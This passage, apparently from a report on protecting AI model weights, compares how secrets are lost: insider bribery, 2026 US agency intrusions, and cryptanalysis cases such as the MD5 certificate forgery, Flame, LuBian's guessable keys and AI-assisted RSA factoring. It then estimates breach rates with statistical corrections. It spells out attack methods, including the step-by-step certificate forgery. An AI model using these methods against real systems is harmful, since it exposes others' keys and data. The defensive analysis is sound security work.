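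Williams received about $1.3 million, or some $160,000 for each component. A US attorney cited a figure of up to $4 million, which may include payments promised in the contracts. L3Harris lost $35 million, about 27 times what Williams received. The buyer had to pay only what Williams would accept, which had little to do with what the files cost to develop or how much damage their loss would do. Training a leading model can cost far more than $35 million, so a state could offer a bribe that looks enormous to an engineer and still spend much less than it would on training such a model.

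Even so, Williams made an unusually large sum compared with the offenders in Herbig's database. Only four of the 209 made $1 million or more (not adjusted for inflation), and none of those four began after 1989. A commercial market for stolen exploits may explain the difference. Williams's buyer advertised openly, so he did not have to approach a foreign embassy.

Like model weights, exploits are files that take skilled people a long time to produce, and a thief can sell copies to anyone. However, a company that discovers an exploit has been stolen can warn the maker of the vulnerable software, and the exploit loses much of its value once users install the fix. Nothing similar would disable stolen weights, but exploits are usually small, so they are easier to steal unnoticed than a large weight file.

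Two rules might have stopped Williams, provided they applied to him as general manager. The first would require more than one person to authorise any copy to a portable drive. The second would send a log of those copies to someone outside his control. Many companies would find it awkward to impose these rules on the person in charge.

### The intrusions of November 2026

In late November 2026, a breach at the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency became public. Intruders got into a system for analysing public and commercially available information, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Straits Times. The article's sources said the breach exposed some unclassified material and put no classified material at risk.

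Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, each confirmed the breach through their own sources. Those sources were also anonymous and spoke soon after the discovery, so their assurances about classified networks could still change.

Investigators believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. Some people close to the investigation suspect China, but nobody has established who was responsible. The tool is weak evidence of China's involvement, because anyone has been able to download it since July and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world. How the hackers first got in is not public.

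Unclassified information can be useful to a spy. A security adviser quoted by Starks pointed out that an intruder who sees what analysts search for can work out what the agencies care about and what they are missing. An AI developer's ordinary office systems could be just as revealing, since they show who has access to the weights and where the company stores them.

The FBI is also investigating a breach of its national crime database, which President Trump appeared to confirm on 21 November. Starks lists an intrusion at the NSA, while the New York Times describes a several-day outage on the agency's classified network that officials said was not caused by an attack. The two reports may concern different events.

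### What vetting, compartments and isolation achieved

| Case | First way in | Decisive step | Through a supplier or partner | How the loss came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1967–1985 | Insider act | Insider act, key compromise | No | Tip from his former wife |
| Snowden, 2012–2013 | Insider act | Insider act, social engineering | Yes | Press reports |
| OPM, 2014 | Key compromise | Key compromise | Yes | The office's own security checks |
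| Vault 7, 2016 | Insider act | Insider act | No | WikiLeaks published it |
| Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Insider act | Insider act | No | Documents spread online |
| Williams, 2022–2025 | Insider act | Insider act | Yes, for the government customers | Warning that a broker had a product |
| CIA and ODNI system, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not public |

Isolation seems to have kept most outsiders away from the best-guarded secrets. In the two cases where outsiders broke in, they reached unclassified systems, while the people who took classified documents or restricted tools already had access to them. But isolation failed in 2008, when malware from a foreign intelligence service got into the US military's classified network on a portable drive. Governments also have reason to keep successful intrusions secret, so the public cases probably make isolation look somewhat better than it is.

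Vetting is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many spies it turned away or deterred. At least 37 of the people in Herbig's database who began spying between 1990 and 2015 held a clearance, or about 1.4 a year. More than four million Americans had clearances in 2015, so there was roughly one known case a year for every three million cleared people. At that rate, a company with 1,000 vetted employees would average one known case in nearly 3,000 years.

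That figure greatly understates the risk for an AI developer. It counts only spies who were caught, and it averages over millions of people, most of whom have nothing a foreign state would pay much for. A few hundred engineers with access to one extremely valuable file would each attract much more attention. Vetting also tends to be weakest after hiring. More than half of the offenders who began since 1990 were at least 40, so an investigation at the start of their careers might have found nothing wrong.

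Compartments helped where the agencies enforced them. Snowden had to ask colleagues for their credentials because his own account could not open everything he wanted, and WikiLeaks probably did not get the CIA's Gold folder. But the agencies often gave administrators and managers a way around the compartments, and they were slow to monitor those people. In September 2016 the House Intelligence Committee cited a recent finding by the CIA's inspector general that the agency had not yet introduced a second login step even for its privileged users.

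## How often the cryptography itself is broken

In almost all the breaches described so far, the attacker took a key, deceived somebody, exploited a bug or already had access. Security engineers have argued for more than thirty years that attackers bypass cryptography far more often than they break it. Three studies often cited for this claim do support it, but they measure different things.

### Three studies of cryptographic failure

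Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, studied fraud at cash machines for *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). British banks encrypted customers' PINs and tended to insist that nobody could withdraw money without the right card and PIN. Anderson collected case histories and found that thieves used much simpler methods than codebreaking. Some watched customers type their PINs, then picked up discarded receipts that showed the full account number and made their own cards. An engineer fitted a small computer inside a cash machine that recorded customers' details. At one bank, a programmer arranged for the system to issue only three different PINs, so that forged cards would be easy to use.

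Anderson concluded that the banks' designers had prepared for the wrong threat, since most fraud came from implementation errors and management failures. He did not rule out cryptanalysis, because some banks still used weak ciphers of their own. His paper collects cases and gives no percentage.

In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 269 cryptographic flaws recorded in a public database of software vulnerabilities between January 2011 and May 2014. About 17% were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs call on to encrypt and sign. The other 83% were in applications that misused a library, for example by failing to check a certificate.

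*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) examines the known vulnerabilities of eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% were cryptographic issues, while 37.2% were memory errors. These errors, which include Heartbleed, can occur in any program written in the same languages.

Both sets of percentages count flaws, and a single flaw may lead to no thefts or to thousands. They also come from databases of faults in particular products. A new attack on the mathematics of a cipher would affect every product that used it, but might get only one entry in such a database, or none. The studies are good evidence that a developer should worry about its code before its cipher, but they can't show how often a well-funded attacker breaks the cipher.

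### Forged signatures and the hash function MD5

Signing a long document directly would be slow, so a signer uses a hash function to reduce it to a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint. This is safe only if nobody can produce two documents with the same fingerprint, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

The hash function MD5 produces a 128-bit fingerprint. Someone trying documents at random would expect to need about 2<sup>64</sup> of them, or 18 billion billion, before two matched. Researchers found signs of weakness in 1996 and produced the first matching pair in 2004. In December 2008 Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 Considered Harmful Today* that they had used the weakness to forge a certificate authority (CA):

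1. They found a CA, RapidSSL, that still signed with MD5, issued certificates automatically and numbered them in sequence.
2. They predicted the serial number and time that RapidSSL would put on a certificate a few days later.
3. On about 200 PlayStation 3 games consoles, they calculated two certificates with the same fingerprint. One was for an ordinary website and the other was for a CA.
4. They bought the ordinary certificate at the predicted moment. The first few attempts failed because other customers' orders had changed the numbering.
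5. They copied RapidSSL's signature onto the second certificate, which could then sign for any website.

The researchers backdated their forged certificate so that it had already expired and nobody could misuse it. Browser makers care about predictable serial numbers because this kind of forgery requires the attacker to predict the serial number and prepare a matching certificate in advance. Predictable serial numbers were the fault in 22 of the 379 CA incidents in the Indiana study.

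The attackers behind Flame, an espionage program discovered in May 2012, used the same kind of forgery. Microsoft ran a licensing service that still issued certificates signed with MD5, and Windows accepted those certificates for signing programs. The attackers forged one, which let an infected computer pose as Microsoft's update service and send other computers on its network malware that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forged certificate dated from February 2010. Marc Stevens, one of the 2008 researchers, analysed it and found an unpublished variant of the attack, so the attackers evidently had capable cryptanalysts.

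The security company Kaspersky found code in an early version of Stuxnet that also appeared in Flame. The Stuxnet attackers used stolen signing keys, so connected groups apparently used both theft and forgery, perhaps choosing whichever was easier.

Ordinary criminals can use cryptanalysis once someone else has worked out the attack. In 2001 researchers showed that wireless networks using WEP, then the standard encryption, were vulnerable because an attacker could recover a network's key from recorded traffic. Free programs soon automated the attack. In 2005 thieves probably used this weakness to enter the network of TJX, an American retailer, through its shops. They stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards.

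### The guessable keys at LuBian

LuBian was a bitcoin mining pool, a group of computers that earned new coins together. On 28 December 2020 someone emptied most of its wallets, taking 127,426 bitcoins worth about $3.5 billion that day, more than twice Bybit's loss. The theft became public only in August 2025, when the analysis firm Arkham traced the coins.

A bitcoin private key, like the AES key described earlier, is a 256-bit number and far too long to guess. But LuBian's software seems to have started its random number generator from a 32-bit number. The keys it produced looked long and random, yet the generator could produce only one result for each starting number:

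- There were 2<sup>32</sup> possible starting numbers, or 4,294,967,296.
- A computer that tested a million a second would finish in 4,295 seconds, or about 72 minutes.
- At the same speed, testing every 256-bit key would take more than 10<sup>63</sup> years.

The thief could tell when a guess at one of LuBian's keys was correct because the public ledger shows which addresses hold coins. Bitcoin's signature scheme was sound, so the failure was in the implementation. An auditor who checked only the length of the keys would have found nothing wrong.

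In October 2025 US prosecutors announced that the government held about 127,000 bitcoins linked to LuBian, but did not explain how it got the keys. A Chinese state agency accused US government hackers of the original theft. The loss caused by this one bad random number generator was about as large as the losses from all the cryptocurrency thefts that Chainalysis recorded in 2025.

### Codebreaking that stayed secret

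A government that can read another country's messages has a strong reason to keep that secret. The two best-documented examples took around half a century to become public.

During the Second World War, Soviet officials encrypted messages with one-time pads, books of random digits that the sender adds to the message. The method is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice. In 1942, under pressure of war, the Soviet printers produced thousands of duplicate pages. Suppose two messages, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, have the same page, k, added to them. An eavesdropper can subtract one encrypted message from the other:

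(m<sub>1</sub> + k) − (m<sub>2</sub> + k) = m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>

The random digits cancel out, and a skilled codebreaker can start to work out both messages from what remains. The Soviets had also encoded the text with a codebook before adding the random digits, so the codebreakers had to reconstruct the codebook too.

American codebreakers began this work, later called Venona, in 1943 and made their first important breaks in 1946. They eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages, and the US government made the project public in 1995. The Soviet Union had learned about it within a few years of the first breaks from two insiders, William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer. Venona took highly skilled cryptanalysts, but it counts as an implementation failure because the pads would have been safe if the Soviets had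 used them correctly.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. They sold many customers machines with weakened ciphers so that they could read the customers' messages. The Germans withdrew in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018. Some customers became suspicious, especially after Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992. Proof of the ownership came only in February 2020, when the Washington Post published Miller's *The Intelligence Coup of the Century*.

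Crypto AG counts as cryptanalysis under the rule set out earlier, because the attack succeeded against machines that worked as their designers intended. It was also a third-party compromise, because the customers' supplier caused the weakness.

| Case | Class | Began | Became public | Hidden for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | Cryptanalysis | By February 2010 | May 2012 | About 2 years |
| LuBian | Implementation failure | December 2020 | August 2025 | About 4½ years |
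| Venona | Implementation failure | 1946 | 1995 | About 49 years |
| Crypto AG | Cryptanalysis, through a supplier | 1970 | 2020 | About 50 years |

Any count of known breaks is therefore a minimum, and the most recent decades are the least complete.

### RSA records and lattice results in 2026

RSA is one of the two main kinds of public-key cryptography that websites use. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the private key. For years researchers have tested their factoring methods on a published list of challenge numbers. The record for the largest number factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

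AI agents helped researchers break RSA encryption at two key sizes in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the researchers ran it on idle machines. Weis concluded that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could now break a 1,024-bit RSA key.

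These records came from faster use of a known method, the number field sieve. For a number N, its work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, which supports Weis's conclusion. A 2,048-bit number, the usual size for websites that use RSA, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. Cryptographers had expected 1,024-bit keys to be broken, and NIST stopped approving them for new signatures after 2013.

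In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one as a way past older protections on digital signatures and the other as a way to factor 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Bulk factoring lets an attacker spread the computing work over many victims. But both weaknesses affect keys that careful organisations should already have replaced.

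On 30 November Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are two of the new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use, while at current sizes it is considerably slower. Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers calculated it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

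Anthropic still recommends both standards but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). That seems reasonable, because confidence in a cipher comes largely from many capable people failing to break it, and lattice standards have had less of this testing than RSA. SIKE, another candidate for post-quantum encryption based on different mathematics, had survived several years of public review before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on one processor core.

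### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice results, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more serious disclosure. They jointly announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

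Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that this warning was unrelated to the lattice results, although some early coverage had connected them (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods.

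Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave some outside confirmation. The NSA had briefed the centre, and he called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The discovery therefore counts as cryptanalysis, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it in a breach.

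### What the NSA told operators to do

The NSA issued separate guidance on 2 December for the people who own, run and supply US national security systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes its main passages. The NSA told them to:

- move to post-quantum cryptography immediately instead of on their earlier schedule;
- record which algorithms each system uses to agree on keys, make signatures and issue certificates;
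- look particularly for algorithms outside its two approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0;
- use RSA keys of about 3,000 bits or the elliptic curve P-384 as the minimum for root keys when they update their infrastructure.

Elliptic curves are the other main basis for public-key cryptography on the web, and the number in a curve's name gives its size in bits. The NSA's examples of unapproved algorithms were elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521, EdDSA (an elliptic-curve signature method), and several older or more specialised methods. P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is therefore unapproved, although the NSA didn't name it. The NSA acknowledged in a footnote that some older systems may still need 2,048-bit RSA.

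The NSA did not state that anyone had broken or weakened P-256 or any other algorithm on the list. It did not name the companies, estimate the cost of an attack or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, therefore goes well beyond what the agency wrote. Every example on the list is a public-key method, not a cipher like AES, which a developer would use to encrypt a weight file. However, public-key cryptography often protects the AES key while it travels between computers.

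The urgency of moving to quantum-resistant encryption also depends on the user. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that, under an existing requirement, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

### Chrome's plan for P-256

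The day after the NSA's guidance, Google announced that it plans to make Chrome stop trusting CA keys that use P-256 from 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). A website will need a new certificate if any CA above it in the chain has such a key. The headline in Martin (2026), *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, could suggest a broader plan to reject everything that uses P-256.

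A website's own P-256 key will still work if the CAs above it use something else, although Google strongly encourages operators to replace those keys too. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculated that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from a CA with a P-256 key. Nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline, so most website owners will get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal. CAs that an organisation has set up for its own use and added to Chrome are exempt.

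If P-256 is weak, it makes sense to treat certificate authorities (CAs) first, because an attacker who calculates a CA's private key can impersonate any website, as the DigiNotar intruder could.

### Whether P-256 is broken

Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He bases this on the NSA's list, which flags P-256 and the similar-sized curve used in the common form of EdDSA, as well as a specialised family of methods that mostly uses curves of about the same strength. The NSA did not flag RSA, and it accepted the larger P-384. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody has announced the progress in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need.

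In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), the security engineer Ryan Hurst drew a more cautious conclusion from the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. In a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, the cryptographer Adam Back similarly noted that the NSA has left P-256 off its approved list since 2015 and dismissed the speculation as "Chinese whispers", as Martin reported.

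The NSA's treatment of RSA is harder to explain. NIST rates P-256 as about equal to 3,072-bit RSA, so it should be stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) asks why the NSA would then tolerate 2,048-bit RSA in older systems but make no such exception for P-256. The NSA may know of equipment that can use only 2,048-bit RSA and of none that is limited to P-256, or P-256 may now be the weaker of the two.

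| Algorithm | NSA guidance for national security systems | Chrome's plan for CA keys |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Flagged as unapproved | No longer trusted from 15 March 2027 |
| 2,048-bit RSA | May be necessary in some older systems | Still trusted |
| P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA | Acceptable for root keys for now | Still trusted |

Chrome's plan strengthens Garrett's second explanation. Martin suggests that Google may only have been following the NSA's older list, CNSA 1.0, and Google does recommend replacement certificates that comply with it. But that list also excludes 2,048-bit RSA, and Chrome will still trust CAs that use it. Schneier also heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but did not know the details. Together, these make a weakness in P-256 more likely than not, but this is still an inference from what other people are replacing.

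"Broken" can also mean very different things. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Imagine a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, the same speed as the machine that searched for an AES key earlier:

| Steps in the attack | Time on the imaginary machine |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> (the best published attack) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2<sup>100</sup> (invented) | About 40,000 years |
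| 2<sup>80</sup> (invented) | About two weeks |

A cryptographer would call P-256 broken in both of the invented cases, but only the last would let anyone forge a signature.

### Projecting the old rate forward

Cryptanalysis will probably remain rare because attackers generally choose the cheapest method that works. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM, a small chip that stores keys inside a computer, costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If calculating a P-256 key costs more than that, a thief with physical access to the computer would do better to attack the chip. A fake job offer costs even less, and the Ronin thieves used one to get into Sky Mavis's network.

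Cryptanalysis could also become much more common and still cause only a small share of breaches. Suppose it now causes 1 breach in every 1,000. If AI makes those breaches ten times as frequent and triples all the others, cryptanalysis would cause 10 of 3,007, or about 0.3%. AI is also getting better at finding ordinary software flaws, so there is no particular reason to expect codebreaking to overtake them as a cause of breaches.

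But the historical rate comes from a period when very few people could find a new weakness in a well-studied cipher, and each attempt might take them years. For MD5, eight years passed between the first signs of weakness and the first pair of inputs with matching hashes, and another four before researchers forged a CA certificate. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months, using general-purpose models they had trained. A third company with a similar model probably could as well. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

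Tangermann reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, had made a similar point about the lattice results. Alperovitch thought they might mean little in practice, but worried that they were "a harbinger of things to come" because they suggested that AI was becoming good at breaking cryptography. The unpublished weaknesses are stronger evidence for his view than the lattice results are.

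The old rate may also have been too low all along. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is weak evidence against this, since the NSA would not necessarily tell even a close ally. Outsiders may now find it harder to follow what AI can do in this field. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed requiring security clearances and an early look at any findings from future work.

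A rate per breach also doesn't show how much damage one mathematical discovery could do. Stealing one company's key leaves other companies' keys safe, but an efficient attack on P-256 would endanger everyone who relies on it at once, however carefully they stored their keys. An attacker could also use it to decrypt traffic recorded years earlier, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

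This risk is smaller for data that loses its value quickly. If openly published models continue to catch up with closed ones in about a year, a recorded transfer of model weights would be worth much less by the time someone could decrypt it in 2030. Forged signatures are a more immediate danger, because an attacker could use them to impersonate a developer's server or make a malicious software update look genuine.

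Organisations can replace vulnerable public-key methods, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Many organisations will begin with a hybrid method that combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic curve, so an attacker must break both. If each half had an independent 5% chance of failing over some period, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the most widely available hybrid uses a 256-bit curve, X25519, which Valsorda suspects is as weak as P-256. If he is right, the hybrid depends almost entirely on ML-KEM, one of the two standards whose mathematics Anthropic now trusts slightly less.

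## Comparing the records and correcting for what they miss

Flame and Crypto AG show that attackers sometimes defeat the mathematics of encryption. It is harder to establish how often they do this rather than steal a key or exploit a bug.

### The counts side by side

Oosthoek and Doerr's *Cyber Security Threats to Bitcoin Exchanges* (2021), an extended version of their study of 36 breaches, has the most useful count for exchanges. Its labels have to be converted into the six cause classes. Key compromise covers six breaches with stolen credentials and one with a guessed password. Software flaw covers four exploited vulnerabilities, one SQL injection and five cases in which the attacker abused a badly designed feature, such as a password reset. Two breaches fit none of the classes, and the cause of 15 is unknown.

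The other figures in the table appeared in earlier sections. Verizon and Mandiant cover companies in general, Serrano and colleagues cover certificate authorities (CAs), Zhao and colleagues cover signed malware, Herbig covers American spies, and Lazar and colleagues cover cryptographic software. An empty cell means the dataset has no count for that class.

| Sector and unit | Cryptanalysis | Implementation failure | Key compromise | Insider act | Social engineering | Software flaw | Other or unknown |
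|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in general, 19,905 breaches | | | 13% | | 22% | 31% | 34% |
| Companies in general, Mandiant's investigations | | | 9% | 6% | 17% | 32% | 36% |
| Bitcoin exchanges, 36 breaches | 0 | | 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Certificate authorities, 379 incidents | | | | | | 91 | 288 |
| Signed malware, 23,252 certificates | | | 284 | | 318 | | 22,650 |
| Espionage, 209 people | | | | At least 147 | | | Up to 62 |
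| Cryptographic software, 269 flaws | | 269 | | | | | |

The cryptanalysis column has only one number, a zero for exchanges. For the other records, the researchers either had no cryptanalysis category or published only their most common categories.

Some of the large numbers are uninformative because they follow from how the researchers chose their cases. Herbig collected only people who had committed espionage or related offences, so most of them were bound to be insiders. Lazar and colleagues collected only cryptographic flaws. The 91 software bugs at CAs mostly produced faulty certificates rather than letting anyone in. Serrano and colleagues attribute ten of the 11 actual break-ins to weak security controls, which could mean an unpatched server, a poor password or both.

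The rows can't be added together because they count different things, including breaches, certificates, people and flaws. Mandiant and Verizon record how the attacker first got in, while Zhao and colleagues record how the attacker got a certificate. The rows also cover different periods, and the leading cause can change between them. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's 2026 report was the first of its 19 annual reports in which software flaws replaced stolen credentials as the leading cause. A combined total would also hide the smaller sectors. Even if cryptanalysis had caused all 36 exchange breaches, it would account for only 0.2% of the total after adding them to Verizon's 19,905 breaches.

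Comparisons between sectors are more reliable when researchers classify the incidents in both the same way. Oosthoek and Doerr compared their 36 cases with 158 incidents at other financial companies, which Verizon's public database describes in the same terms. Stolen credentials made up 17% of the exchange breaches and 15% of the others. Abused features made up 14% of the exchange breaches but only about 1% of the others, probably because many exchanges were young companies running poorly tested software.

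### How much a zero can hide

Suppose that a fraction p of all breaches involve cryptanalysis. The chance that n independent breaches include no such case is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true share were higher than 3/n, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. For the 36 exchange breaches, 3/n is about 8%, and for 379 CA incidents it would be 0.8%. These are upper limits, and the true shares could be far lower.

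The limit for exchanges should be higher, because a breach with an unknown cause could have involved cryptanalysis. Counting only the 21 breaches with known causes, 3/n is about 14%. Most of those 21 breaches also happened before 2016. In Oosthoek and Doerr's table, the cause is unknown for six of the 22 breaches before 2016 and for nine of the 14 from 2016 onwards, which leaves five recent breaches with a known cause. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number, but the original formula gives a limit of 45%. The exchange data are therefore almost no help in estimating how often attackers used cryptanalysis in the later years.

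The count of cryptanalysis cases among CAs may not be zero. In an appendix, Serrano and colleagues describe a Malaysian CA that in 2011 issued 22 certificates with 512-bit keys, which attackers duplicated and used to sign malware. The attackers probably calculated the private keys by factoring, although they could have stolen them. By the formula given earlier for the number field sieve, factoring a 512-bit number takes about 1/250,000 as much work as factoring the 896-bit number that Weis factored in 2026. Someone classifying the incident could call it cryptanalysis, or an implementation failure because the keys were too short to be safe. Counting it as one case of cryptanalysis in 379 raises the upper limit from 0.8% to about 1.3%.

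The same study's categories could hide other cases. It lists two incidents at RapidSSL in 2008, the year Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues forged that company's signature. The study has no category for cryptanalysis, so such an attack would probably fall under outdated hash functions, predictable serial numbers or false certificates.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Nine of the 11 hacks of CAs and their partners came to light in 2011, and Serrano and colleagues note evidence linking DigiNotar's intruder to attacks on Comodo, StartCom, GlobalSign and possibly KPN. If one person carried out most of these hacks, they mainly reflect that person's habits. The same problem affects the exchange thefts by North Korean groups, which tend to reuse methods that have worked.

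### Breaches that nobody finds

Some kinds of breach are less likely than others to come to light. Let s be the share of known breaches that belong to the less visible kind, and let d be its chance of detection divided by the chance for other breaches. If d is 0.1, ten of these breaches take place for every one that would have come to light at the ordinary rate. The true share is then

s / (s + d(1 − s))

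For example, suppose that one of 100 known breaches was cryptanalysis and d is 0.1. The one known case stands for ten real ones, while the 99 others stand for themselves. Cryptanalysis then makes up 10 of 109 breaches, or about 9%. (If investigators also miss some of the other breaches, both numbers grow in proportion and the share stays the same.)

| Share of known breaches | True share if d = 0.5 | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.01 |
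|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

When the observed share is zero, the formula returns zero for any value of d, so we have to apply it to the upper sampling limit instead. For exchanges, that limit is 8%, which becomes about 46% if d is 0.1. The 36 cases give no reason to believe that cryptanalysis causes almost half of exchange breaches, but they could not rule it out if cryptanalysis were that much harder to detect.

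Nobody has measured d, but there is reason to think it is well below 1 for the most capable attackers. RAND reports that many of the national security experts it interviewed knew of attacks by well-resourced states, and that the vast majority of these never became public. It concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations "would systematically underestimate the feasibility and frequency of advanced attack vectors".

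RAND's warning applies to everything states do, including bribery and theft by insiders. If states hide their bribed employees and their codebreaking equally well, correcting for hidden cases raises both counts without changing the ratio between them. Codebreaking may be better hidden, since an eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic doesn't have to touch the victim's computers or recruit anyone who might confess.

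Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges usually become known, though it is often unclear how they happened. A developer might never notice that its weights were stolen, so d is likely to be lower for weights than for coins.

The CA data allow a rough estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Eighteen root authorities in the study by Serrano and colleagues reported 67 of their own incidents, and outsiders found another 145 involving them. The remaining 59 authorities and auditors reported none of their own, while outsiders found 167. If the second group had noticed and disclosed problems at the same rate as the first, it would have reported about 77 (167 × 67/145). Serrano and colleagues similarly suggest that tens of incidents are missing.

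Willingness to report can also change quickly. Authorities themselves disclosed 8% of the incidents in the 2017 data and 31% of those in 2018. A trend over those two years could therefore come partly from greater openness.

### One loss against hundreds

Counting each breach once gives small and large losses equal weight. Oosthoek and Doerr studied 36 breaches in which at least 1,156,399 bitcoins disappeared, and they attribute 850,000 of those (74%) to the 2014 collapse of Mt. Gox. With the lower modern estimate of 650,000, Mt. Gox still accounts for about two-thirds of the total, reduced to match.

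Oosthoek and Doerr give the Mt. Gox collapse no VERIS category and note that secondary sources suspected an insider. In Nilsson's later reconstruction, the theft began with a copied key file. Mt. Gox accounts for most of the bitcoins in the dataset, so most of the total falls under unknown, insider act or key compromise depending on which explanation a coder accepts. A ranking of categories by value can therefore depend more on the quality of the Mt. Gox investigation than on the other 35 cases combined.

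Rare causes can also account for most of the losses. Suppose 999 breaches caused by ordinary methods cost $500,000 each, and one caused by a bad random number generator costs $1 billion. The ordinary breaches cost about $500 million in total, so the single failure accounts for two-thirds of the damage but only 0.1% of the breaches. The theft from LuBian was a real example of such a failure, but it isn't in the exchange row because LuBian was a mining pool.

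The size of an AI developer's loss doesn't depend much on how its weights are stolen. A thief who bribes an engineer to copy the weights gets the same file as one who decrypts a backup. The method matters more for how many developers are affected at once, since a break in a shared algorithm could expose all of them.

### Successes without attempts

Breach reports count attacks that worked. To judge a defence, we would also want to know how many attacks it stopped. Suppose ten breaches came from deceptive emails and ten from bribed employees. If attackers had sent a million emails and offered twelve bribes, staff would have resisted almost every email but refused only two bribes. The two methods would still look equally dangerous in the breach count.

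Binance's figure of 57 other attempts stopped in 2026 is unusual because it gives some idea of how many attempts were made in total. But the company decides what counts as an attempt. One firm might log every suspicious email, while another logs only those that an employee opened.

Breach records don't show how often attackers tried to break a cipher, so they can't distinguish between two explanations for a low count of successful cryptanalysis. Attackers may have tried hard and failed, which would be good evidence that the cipher is strong. Or they may never have tried because something else was easier, in which case the low count isn't evidence either way. Public research can help tell these apart, since cryptographers publish their attempts on well-known ciphers.

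### Why a strong defence can look unnecessary

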